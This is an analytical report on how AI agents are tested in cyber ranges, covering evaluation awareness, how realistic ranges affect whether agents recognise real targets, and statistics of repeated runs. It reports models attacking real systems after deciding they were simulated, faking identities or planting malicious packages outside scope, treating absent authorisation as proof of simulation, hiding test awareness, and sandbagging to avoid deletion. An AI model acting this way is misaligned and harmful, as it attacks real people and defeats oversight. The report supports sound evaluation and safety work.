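Anthropic's internal research model reached the public Internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing where it was. The certificates it checked were genuine, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire Internet. It then assumed that the machines next to its target were other contestants' targets, and broke into one.

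Fresh copies of the model thought that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real Internet, while the original had thought that 31% did. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so it wasn't a fluke. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the Internet was real, the model left the real targets alone in every replay but always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

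The model had no good way to give up. When researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns in every rerun that began when the target disappeared. In reruns that began while it was considering whether the Internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A working exit takes little effort to provide, and it might have prevented the attacks in both cases, whatever the models believed.

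### Whether newer models do the same

Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic cautions that a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates, because another AI system ran this exercise and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks or unclear permissions in ordinary use. The biggest difficulty is that models are right when they call this environment simulated. The two newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had called it simulated, and the test can't show whether they had good grounds for saying so or had found a convenient excuse.

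Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulated challenges, but AISI counted a narrower kind of action, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of tests. Mythos 5 was the worst model in both, so that finding is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

### Whether better ranges make reality harder to recognise

Range builders try to remove whatever distinguishes a range from the real internet. The better they do this, the less an agent learns about where it is from seeing something realistic. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much less.

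Let p be the probability that a target is real before the agent examines it. Suppose a share r of real targets has some realistic sign, such as years of customer records, and a share s of simulated targets has it too. An agent that sees the sign should then put the probability that the target is real at

pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)s)

The following numbers are purely illustrative. The prior p is 1%, and the sign appears on 90% of real targets.

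| Share of simulated targets with the sign | Probability that the target is real |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 99% |
| 1% | about 48% |
| 50% | about 2% |

As ranges improve, the same customer records change from strong evidence that a target is real to almost no evidence. Seeing several signs helps only if they are independent. Ten independent signs, each present on half of all simulated targets, would raise the probability that the target is real from 1% to 78%, but a good copy of a company includes all ten.

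The prior also matters. If the prompt says that there is no Internet access, p may drop to 0.1%, and even a sign found on only 1% of simulated targets raises the probability to only about 8%. Training may have a similar effect. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one when unsure.

The argument is weaker for signs that a builder can't copy. No range has the private key for a major website's certificate, so a valid certificate should show that an agent has reached the real site, provided the agent's commands really run. Mythos 5 reasoned this way in one of AISI's simulated challenges and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An AI model was making up the results of Mythos 5's commands, apparently including the certificate check.

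The realism of the ranges doesn't explain much of what Mythos 5 did in 2026 either. Fresh copies of the model could tell that most of the outputs came from real systems, and stronger evidence of this changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. Less realistic ranges would therefore probably not have prevented its attack. Realism is more worrying with a future agent that reasons well, because such an agent could correctly put the chance that a target is real at 2%. If it attacked 50 such targets because each was probably simulated, it would hit one real system on average.

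### Permission instead of appearance

One reply is that an agent shouldn't need to work out whether its target is real. If it attacks only what the tester has permitted, builders can make ranges as realistic as they like.

The Opus 4.7 incident supports this. The model recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When Anthropic questioned it, 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had authorisation. It thought the most likely explanation was that the organisers had an arrangement with the company. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

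Researchers then reran the attack with different additions to the transcript:

| Added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | about 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

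Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. But the tester has to define the scope of that permission precisely. Permission to attack a company by name would not have helped here, because the real company had nearly the same name. A list of network addresses would have excluded the real company without revealing which machine was vulnerable.

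Models can also find arguments for ignoring a limit. Mythos 5 sometimes told Järviniemi and colleagues that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be simulated. It treated the lack of authorisation, which was a good reason to stop, as evidence that it could continue. Permission should depend on the stated scope, but Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's simulated challenges shows that stating the scope doesn't ensure that an agent will comply.

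Signs that a system is real should still make an agent more cautious. Testers make mistakes, so an agent that finds what look like real customer records on a permitted machine has good reason to stop and ask, even though the scope allows it to go on. Signs of a simulation should never lead it to do more than the scope allows. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a similar position from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should behave, which calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". In a realistic range, an agent like this would stop often, so somebody has to be available to answer it, or the test will measure its caution instead of its skill.

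### When models suspect a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Different ways of measuring it give very different figures. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for it in the models' reasoning and asked the models afterwards what the test was for. cheema reports scores from Anthropic's own audits, which used the models' internal activity.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate |
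|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning that called the results of its commands fabricated | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 24% |
| Mythos 5 | Reasoning that raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Answers, when asked, that the test was at least partly about alignment | 45% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 32% |

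A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested can bias results either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which a task was given one extra sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

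*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Those episodes may have differed in other ways, a problem that peralice avoided by changing only one sentence. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The effect probably varies by model, so testers have to measure it for each one. cheema complains that Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 contains little about it.

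An agent's awareness that it is in a range weakens conclusions about capability less. If an agent breaks into a well-built range, it has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have tried. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

Conclusions about behaviour are much more likely to be distorted by an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80 of 100 runs and attacks outsiders in none of them, but does attack outsiders in 4 of the other 20. The overall rate is 4%, while the rate in the runs without suspicion is 20%. The higher figure is the better guide to what the agent would do on a production system, unless the runs that made it suspicious also offered the least temptation to attack. If it suspects a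 test in every run, the tester has no runs without suspicion to use for comparison. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a new model for much the same reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same while attacking real people. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves much less weight.

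## How far results carry over to real networks

An agent may behave the same way inside and outside a range and still get different results, because the networks differ. A range is representative if results in it predict results on the real networks of interest. Checking this requires first specifying those networks and the result to predict.

### Representative of what

To describe the population of real networks of interest, a tester has to specify the organisations, their defences and the attackers they face. The attackers matter because a company that is safe from an outsider using a model's public version may not be safe from a dishonest employee using a version without safeguards.

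The tester also has to state a quantity. For example, a tester could predict that an agent that starts outside the network and can spend $500 will, within three days, take control of 30% of British companies that have 50 to 500 staff and nobody watching the network at night. The figures here are invented, but a prediction this specific could turn out false. The claim "AI can now hack companies" is too vague to test because it specifies neither a population nor a quantity.

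Let s(N) be the agent's chance of success on network N. The claim is about the average of s(N) over the population of networks. The ε defined earlier compares a range with only one real environment, so a perfect copy of one company's network could have an ε of zero and still be a poor predictor of the agent's success at every other company.

A range may also rank models correctly even if the success rates it measures are wrong. If one model beats another both in the range and on most real networks, a developer can use the range to decide which model needs stronger safeguards, even if both scores are far too high. But a company that wants to know its own risk needs an accurate success rate.

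### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range in 2026, is a good test of how much one range can predict. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

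*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory with its own top administrators, so control of one doesn't automatically give control of the others. Administrators have to work from a dedicated workstation, traffic between internal machines is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software on each machine looks for attacks.

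The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no login. It had to gain administrative control of the research forest's Windows systems by recovering the main administrator's password hash. AISI gave it that goal and no hints.

The biggest change from *The Last Ones* was that AISI had not planted a route for the agent to find, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Three OpenAI models tried the range:

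| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, although they describe only its best run. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with writing one, and that it does not show how long human attackers would need.

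Both Astra models went beyond known techniques. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and they built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, which gave agents less reason to do it because each contained a weakness planted for them to find.

### Which way the caveats push

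Zero Energy differs from a real company under attack in at least ten ways. Some make its success rates higher than they would be on a real network, and others make them lower.

| Difference from a real attack | The range's success rate is probably |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | Too high |
| The models' safeguards are off | Too high for users of the public versions |
| One Windows protection is off | Too high for companies that use it |
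| Patches date from before September 2026 | Too high for companies that patch quickly |
| No cloud identity services | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| No staff to deceive | Too low |
| Small network without old systems | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| A router error gave extra access | Too high for attackers who start outside |
| Limited scaffold and budget, no human help | Too low |
| No Internet access | Too low |

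The lack of responders is probably the most important difference from a real network. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI defender investigated its alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to disconnect a machine or change a password. The result therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them.

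Separate tests suggest that the newer models haven't improved at staying hidden. On a set of short evasion tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On Zero Energy, the gap between the same two models was as large as possible. It might have been smaller if Zero Energy had also required getting past defenders.

The effect of switching off the safeguards depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, so they don't give the chance that a whole attack gets through. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but an attack that lasts 15 hours needs the model to keep complying. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version that refuses less. The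 results without safeguards are the relevant ones for an attacker who gets such a version or steals the model.

AISI turned off Windows' virtualization-based security because it did not work well inside the range's virtual machines. This protection uses a small hypervisor to keep some secrets out of reach of the rest of the system. Turning it off disabled features such as Credential Guard, which protects login secrets on a machine that an attacker has taken over. Whether Credential Guard would have stopped the models depends on the routes they took. The same problem could affect other ranges that run Windows in virtual machines.

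When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the Windows systems lacked any patches issued since the start of September, so they were at least two months behind. Many real companies are further behind, so the range may have been better patched than their networks. For a company that installs patches within days, the effect of the missing patches depends on whether the models used flaws that those patches would have closed. Some evidence suggests that recent flaws are harder for the models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

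Most organisations now use cloud services to verify users' identities, and AISI says a network without any is unusual. Such services would have removed some of the machines the models attacked and added new settings that could be misconfigured. The Zero Energy results don't indicate which effect would be larger.

Having real staff on a network would mostly make an attack easier, because the attacker could send them phishing emails or find passwords they had left in documents. Old systems and forgotten accounts would provide more ways in but also give the agent more to search. Extra machines made the planted attack harder to complete in Jiang and colleagues' ranges, but they may also add routes on a network where none was planted.

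An accidental router error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 describes the result as a position of "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no login. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Until then, Zero Energy provides better evidence about what happens after a break-in than about the break-in.

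Better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human partner could all raise the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but it might have with more time or different prompts. With Internet access, the models could also have looked up documentation.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about what the models can do, because they solved this network and could probably do more with better support. But the findings don't set a minimum success rate for real networks, where the rate could be lower than 100% for any of the reasons in the table.

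The directions of these effects alone don't give a corrected success rate, because nobody has measured how large the effects are. Testers could measure some of them by changing one feature of the range at a time. For example, twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with the router repaired would cost roughly $2,000 in model usage at the median price. Adding a defender agent would cost more but would address the largest gap. Testing the missing Windows protection would probably require physical machines.

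### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are strong evidence about Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run faced the same layout, flaws and router error.

Suppose a tester draws m networks at random from the population and does k runs on each. The variance of the average success rate, which measures how far it is likely to fall from the true average, is

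(τ² + σ²/k) ÷ m

Here τ² is how much the agent's chance of success varies between networks, and σ² is how much the outcome varies between runs on the same network. More runs on the same network reduce only the σ² part. If an agent always succeeds on half of all networks and always fails on the rest, σ² is zero and a twelfth run on a network gives no information beyond the first. Zero Energy's results looked much like this, since each model solved either all of its completed runs or none.

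The number of networks therefore sets the limit. Treat each network as one that the agent can solve or one that it can't, and let q be the share it can solve. If a tester draws n networks at random, the chance that the agent solves them all is qⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent solves every network in a random sample, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of networks it can solve is 5% for a sample of one, 69% for eight and 95% for 59. The bound for one network is so low because an agent that could solve only one network in 20 would still succeed on a single randomly drawn network 5% of the time.

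The twelve runs give a lower bound of 78% on the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy in one more run. Because all twelve were on the same network, that bound does not apply to the share of real networks that the model could solve. Even 5% is too high a lower bound for that share, because it assumes that AISI drew Zero Energy at random from real networks.

Range builders can't sample company networks at random, because nobody has a list of them all and companies don't publish the details needed to copy them. Builders choose a design that experts consider plausible, that their hypervisor can run and that they can finish in a few months. They leave out what is hard to imitate, so many ranges lack cloud services and staff. Several ranges by one team are likely to share these omissions, so they provide less evidence about real networks than the same number of unrelated networks would.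 At five months each, building 59 ranges like Zero Energy one after another would take almost 25 years.

Generators produce ranges much faster, and a tester can sample their output at random. But the bound then applies only to networks the generator can produce. If an agent solved a thousand of these ranges, that would be excellent evidence about how it would do on the next one from the same generator, but it would not show how closely any of them resembles a real company's network.

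Some claims need only one network, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, and one of the criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results support for that rating. The dispute is therefore over whether Zero Energy was hardened enough to count, and its missing patches and the router error are better objections to the rating than the small number of ranges.

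Researchers can also reason from one network to others without random sampling. An agent that can break into a well-defended network should be able to break into one that is weaker in every respect. This inference is reasonable, and it probably covers many small companies that run their own Windows servers and have nobody watching them. It doesn't cover a company with worse passwords than Zero Energy but a better security team.

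### Real software and devices

FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular, uses real products instead of an imitation company. The model gets a piece of current software or hardware and a goal that a program can check, such as running its own code on the target. Irregular does not plant a flaw or provide an attack path. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

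GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A test with 226 targets can show how much success varies from one target to another, which a single range can't. Zero Energy separated the two models completely. On FrontierCyber, the newer model did much better than the older one but still failed on most targets. If the challenges were a random sample of such targets, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate across the whole population would be about 32% to 44%. But Irregular chose the challenges, so they aren't a random sample, and several may involve related products. They still cover far more variety than one network.

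The predictions of difficulty were not very accurate below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that experts expect to be difficult may not be difficult for a model. The same doubt applies to ranges, and AISI admits that it can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

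Flaws found in real products also carry over to real networks, even if the range does not closely resemble one. GPT-6 Astra found a way to run its own code on a widely used open-source database, using a flaw present in several release series, including the latest. Anyone who runs an affected version has that flaw, whereas a fault in the layout of Zero Energy may exist nowhere else.

An attacker still has to reach the database, and many companies keep theirs behind a firewall. The model also ran its own code through a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the content sandbox that normally confines such code, so a real attack would need a second flaw. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found that an app allowed to read text messages could also change or delete them, but the user would first have to install such an app.

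Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. The Zero Energy result seems to contradict this because the two tests use "hardened" for different things. In FrontierCyber the model has to defeat a particular product, while on a network it can look for the weakest of many. Suppose a network has ten components, any one of which would let the attacker in, and the agent can defeat each with an independent probability of 30%. It will get in 97% of the time, even though it can defeat only three of the ten on average. Good network designers try to prevent this by requiring an attacker to get past several protections in a row.

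FrontierCyber leaves out almost everything that makes up an organisation, including the connections between products, users' permissions and engineers' setup mistakes.

### AISI's own cloud platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's two-week search for those mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy was completely separate from the production system and held no real data, but its configuration was close enough that the findings applied to both.

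The exercise assumed an attacker who had one researcher's ordinary access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal login details. The teams used several models in three ways: a coding agent reviewed the source code, an agent probed the live staging system by itself, and a security researcher worked with a model, approving each action before it ran.

Both approaches that used the live system uncovered a fault that nobody at AISI knew about. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to access other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the fault.

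A range can't provide this kind of evidence, because its faults are either planted or left over from building a system that nobody depends on. AISI's platform had the faults that build up as engineers add features and make compromises for people who need to get work done. If the question is only whether AISI's platform was secure, the result also doesn't need to generalize to other systems, because the attack showed where the platform was insecure.

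The exercise also measured the human effort needed to check a model's reports, which ranges tend to hide. Reviewing the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of the problems were less serious than their ratings or could not be exploited at all. Some were deliberate compromises, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so source code review took the least effort to start but the most human time overall. A range that gives credit only for completed attacks does not penalize false reports.

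The staging copy had the same detection systems as production. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. These results partly fill the largest gap in Zero Energy. They suggest that whether a company notices such an agent depends heavily on which product it has bought, though a flag only helps if someone acts on it.

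The exercise covers only one platform, so it has the same weakness as a single range when used as evidence about other organisations. It also produced no success rate, because its aim was to find and repair faults. A research platform changes often and gives its users unusual freedom, so it may contain more mistakes than a bank's payment system. Finding such a fault there may therefore not mean that most other organisations have one, even though the body that had it specialises in AI attacks.

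### Attacks on real organisations

Reports of actual attacks describe real networks, with real defenders and staff. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

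That is very different from the original research the Astra models did on Zero Energy, but it doesn't contradict the range result, because these attackers mostly had weaker models and chose easier targets. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password has no reason to spend 15 hours looking for an unknown flaw. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the accidental break-ins during the summer's tests also relied on basic methods.

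Incident reports are biased because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. They also seldom record how many attempts failed, so the success rate is usually unknown. For example, 50 reported break-ins could come from 60 attempts or 60,000.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, warns against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards, but it expected such attacks to be detectable. The evidence supports that wording, including the decision not to put a number on the proportion.

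To estimate the share of companies whose networks an agent could get into, somebody would have to choose companies at random, get their permission, and test agents on separate copies of their networks, as AISI did with its own platform. If an agent got into 30 of 59 copies, the share for all companies would be between roughly 38% and 64%. Refusals would bias the sample, probably towards companies with better security, and good staging copies are scarce. But we would still learn more about real networks from a few dozen imperfect copies than from several hundred further runs on Zero Energy.

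## Whether a result can be repeated

An agent that breaks in on one run may fail on the next with the same machines and instructions. A tester therefore needs repeated runs to find out how dependable a result is on that range, though they reveal little about how the agent would perform on other networks.

### Repeating, rebuilding and redesigning

Under the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, a result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same range and agent. It is reproducible if another team gets it after rebuilding the test from the original files, and replicable if another team gets it by testing the same claim on a range of its own design. *KheOps* (2023), a paper about repeating experiments on distributed computers, reprints these definitions. Older papers may use "reproducibility" and "replicability"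 the other way round, because the ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 (*Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*, 2024).

Some mistakes show up only when somebody designs a new range. Zero Energy's router error gave agents extra access, and a team that rebuilt the range from AISI's files would copy the error and get the same misleading result.

The ACM requires measurements to agree "with stated precision". An AI agent's commands differ from run to run, so testers have to compare success rates and decide beforehand how much difference to allow. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) quotes the standard vocabulary of measurement science, which adds that the repeats should take place within a short period. This makes sense for AI agents because a model or a collection of software can change within weeks.

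### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | What can happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random model output | One different command leads to a different attack | Many runs, and a report of the spread |
| Changed model version | The developer updates a model but keeps its name | A record of the exact version, or a stored copy |
| Timing between machines | A slow server makes a login fail | Spare capacity and synchronised clocks |
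| Expired certificates and licences | A website or a whole machine stops working | Long-lived certificates and permanent licences |
| Software updates | A patch closes the intended route | Pinned versions |
| Live outside content | Somebody publishes a solution | A frozen mirror |
| Leftovers from earlier runs | An agent finds a password that another agent left | A rebuild of every machine and shared service |
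| Scaffold changes | A new prompt raises or lowers the score | A fixed, published version of the scaffold |

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can often make the software always pick the most likely token, but a model on a developer's servers may still produce different text from one run to the next, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is most likely. With this setting, testers also don't see the other attacks that the model might have tried.

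Testers can store an open-weight model and run it again years later, but they can't store a closed model, and its developer may withdraw it.

Scaffolds are easy to change and hard to describe fully. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list theirs as version "0.7.4+", where the plus sign stands for their own modifications, so another team that installed version 0.7.4 would have different software. In long sessions the agent sometimes stopped to wait for instructions, and an operator typed "continue". This gave the agent no tactical help, but a team that treated the pause as the end of the run would record a lower score.

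McFadyen and colleagues avoided much of this in their non-cyber tests by using the same scaffold for every model. They also published details of the scaffold, such as that it replaces old text with a summary at 130,000 tokens. They argue that testers should report such choices as part of the result.

### What snapshots and frozen copies can't fix

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine, sometimes including the contents of its memory. Restoring it undoes an agent's changes to that machine, but doesn't remove what the agent left on shared services or the public Internet. After the restore, the machine's clock shows the time of the snapshot until something corrects it.

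Configuration as code means describing the range in text files that software uses to build it, as SEED and Kathará do. Other teams can read these files, compare two versions and rebuild the range on their own hardware. But if the files specify the latest version of a web server, they will produce a different range next year.

Pinning solves that by naming an exact version of each program. The publisher may later withdraw that version, so the builder also needs a frozen mirror that holds a copy. Licences can still expire even with both in place.

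Recorded traffic gives every test the same background activity and the same replies, but only to requests that match the recording.

Even with all these files, rebuilding somebody else's experiment takes a lot of work, though AI agents may reduce it. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers used Anthropic's Claude to reproduce experiments from three fields on a shared research network. Claude sped up installing software, adapting code and debugging. People still had to assemble the workflow, interpret the results and judge whether they were valid.

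### How much five runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs. The observed success rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate p runs from about 15% to 95%. The lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would be a surprise, with a probability of only 2.5%:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.147

The upper end, about 0.947, is the value at which three or fewer successes would be equally surprising. More runs narrow the interval slowly:

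| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 50 | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

Two small sets of runs can give different results even when neither the agent nor the range has changed. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, two sets of five runs will differ by at least two successes about a third of the time.

News reports often overlook chance variation between runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* contrasts the newer version of Mythos Preview with the earlier one, which "had managed just 3 of 10". If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time, so those runs alone can't establish that the model improved. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never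 finished, are better evidence.

Some charts also make results look more certain than they are. Liu and colleagues shade the area between the best and worst of three runs, and AISI does the same with its runs on *The Last Ones*. If runs are independent and ties are rare, the chance that the next run falls outside the range of n earlier runs is 2 ÷ (n + 1), or 50% after three runs and 18% after ten. The shaded range also tends to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

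Testers can save runs by stopping early on tasks whose results are already clear. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch presents optstop, an AISI tool that repeats a task until the estimate is precise or stable enough. On a test of 200 items with ten planned attempts each, it removed 57% to 97% of the attempts without changing the overall conclusions. It is more cautious with weak models, whose rare successes are easy to miss. The savings would probably be smaller on a range with a single final goal, where there are no easy items to cut short. Testers also have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the score looks good overestimates the agent.

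### Runs that influence one another

These intervals assume that the outcome of one run doesn't affect another. That assumption fails if agents can find what earlier agents left behind, as they did in AISI's July test. If the first agent leaves a stolen password on a shared server and nine others use it, the ten successes provide little more evidence than one.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always end the same way. Then n runs contain about as much information as

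n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ten runs and ρ = 0.5, that is only 1.8. Testers seldom know ρ, so they do better to prevent the influence by giving each run its own copy of every service.

Repeated runs can also fail for a shared reason. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on the larger of their two training labs, lost connections or frozen tools ended eight runs with at most one flag found. They reported the best run, which found 8 of 27 flags. An average over all ten would mostly have reflected these faults, but reporting only the best run favours whichever model gets the most attempts.

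Testers also have to decide whether to count a run that breaks down. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 runs, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving that run out gives a confidence interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate, while counting it as a failure gives 62% to almost 100%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls the problem unrelated, which would justify leaving the run out. Leaving it out would be wrong if the agent had crashed the server itself, since a real attacker can make that mistake too.

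### Variation within a range and between ranges

Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs on one range and 1 of 10 on another. Pooling the runs gives a success rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, but the observed rates on the two ranges were 90% and 10%, both outside that interval.

The variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p). This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the pooled runs and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each range. The remaining 0.16 comes from the difference between the ranges, so in this example the choice of range accounts for 64% of the variation.

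AISI accounts for both kinds of variation when it estimates time horizons from its shorter tasks. It draws a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of runs for each task, and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the estimates as the error band. AISI also offers HiBayES, a statistical tool that models this kind of layered data directly.

In spring 2026 AISI had only two ranges, *The Last Ones* and Cooling Tower, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates.

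### Oak Ridge's range for security products

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built a range specifically for repeated comparisons. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes a range kept separate from the laboratory's own network, with one computer that could switch Internet access on and off. The team stored the experiments so that they could test more products later and compare them with earlier ones. The range hosted two prize challenges for the US Navy, both for security products that use machine learning.

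The challenge on malware detection used 100,000 files, half of them harmless. About 1,000 of the malicious files were new malware that no product had seen before. Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *AI ATAC 1*, report tests of eight products on every file, or 800,000 trials. For each trial, the software

1. restored a fresh virtual machine with the product installed,
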